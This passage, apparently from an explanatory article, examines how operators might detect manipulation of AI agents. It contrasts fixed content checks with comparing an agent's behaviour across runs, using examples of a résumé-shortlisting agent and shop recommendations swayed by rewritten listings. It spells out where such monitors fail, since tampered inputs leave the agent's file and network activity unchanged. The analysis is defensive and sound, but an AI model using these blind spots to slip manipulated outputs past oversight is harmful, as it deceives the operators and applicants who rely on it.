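When the operator knows in advance what an answer must contain, ordinary code can check for it. For the medication chatbot, the code could check that every answer about taking a drug includes the leaflet's passage on contraindications. This needs no sampling or model calls, but someone must first mark the essential passages, and the code must be able to recognise the questions that call for them. It doesn't help with a shortlist, because the employer doesn't know beforehand who should be on it.

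### Comparing the agent with its own past

Hirschberg proposes comparing an agent's behaviour with its behaviour in earlier runs. He argues that checking a single output can confirm that its form is valid but not that it is the right choice, and that a record of earlier runs provides the missing basis for comparison. His company sells a product that records which network addresses an agent contacts, which files it opens, which processes it starts and the order of its calls.

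Such a record could expose an email to an address the agent has never used. It is much less likely to expose a manipulated shortlist, because the agent opens the same 200 résumés, calls the same model and saves five names either way. Hirschberg lists selection among the things to watch, but gives no results for it.

An operator could record which applicants the agent shortlists, but each job draws a different pool, so there is no established baseline for who should make the list. If three of the five shortlisted applicants come from the same company, the cause might be a manipulated résumé, or the company might have just closed its local warehouse.

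The idea suits a shop better, because the same toasters compete for similar requests every day. If a toaster's share of recommendations rises from 5% to 60% on the day its seller rewrites the listing, someone should read the new text. A price cut or a model update on the same day could also explain the rise, so the shop would need to rerun the old listing with the new price or model. If the seller manipulated the listing before the shop began keeping records, the inflated share would look normal.
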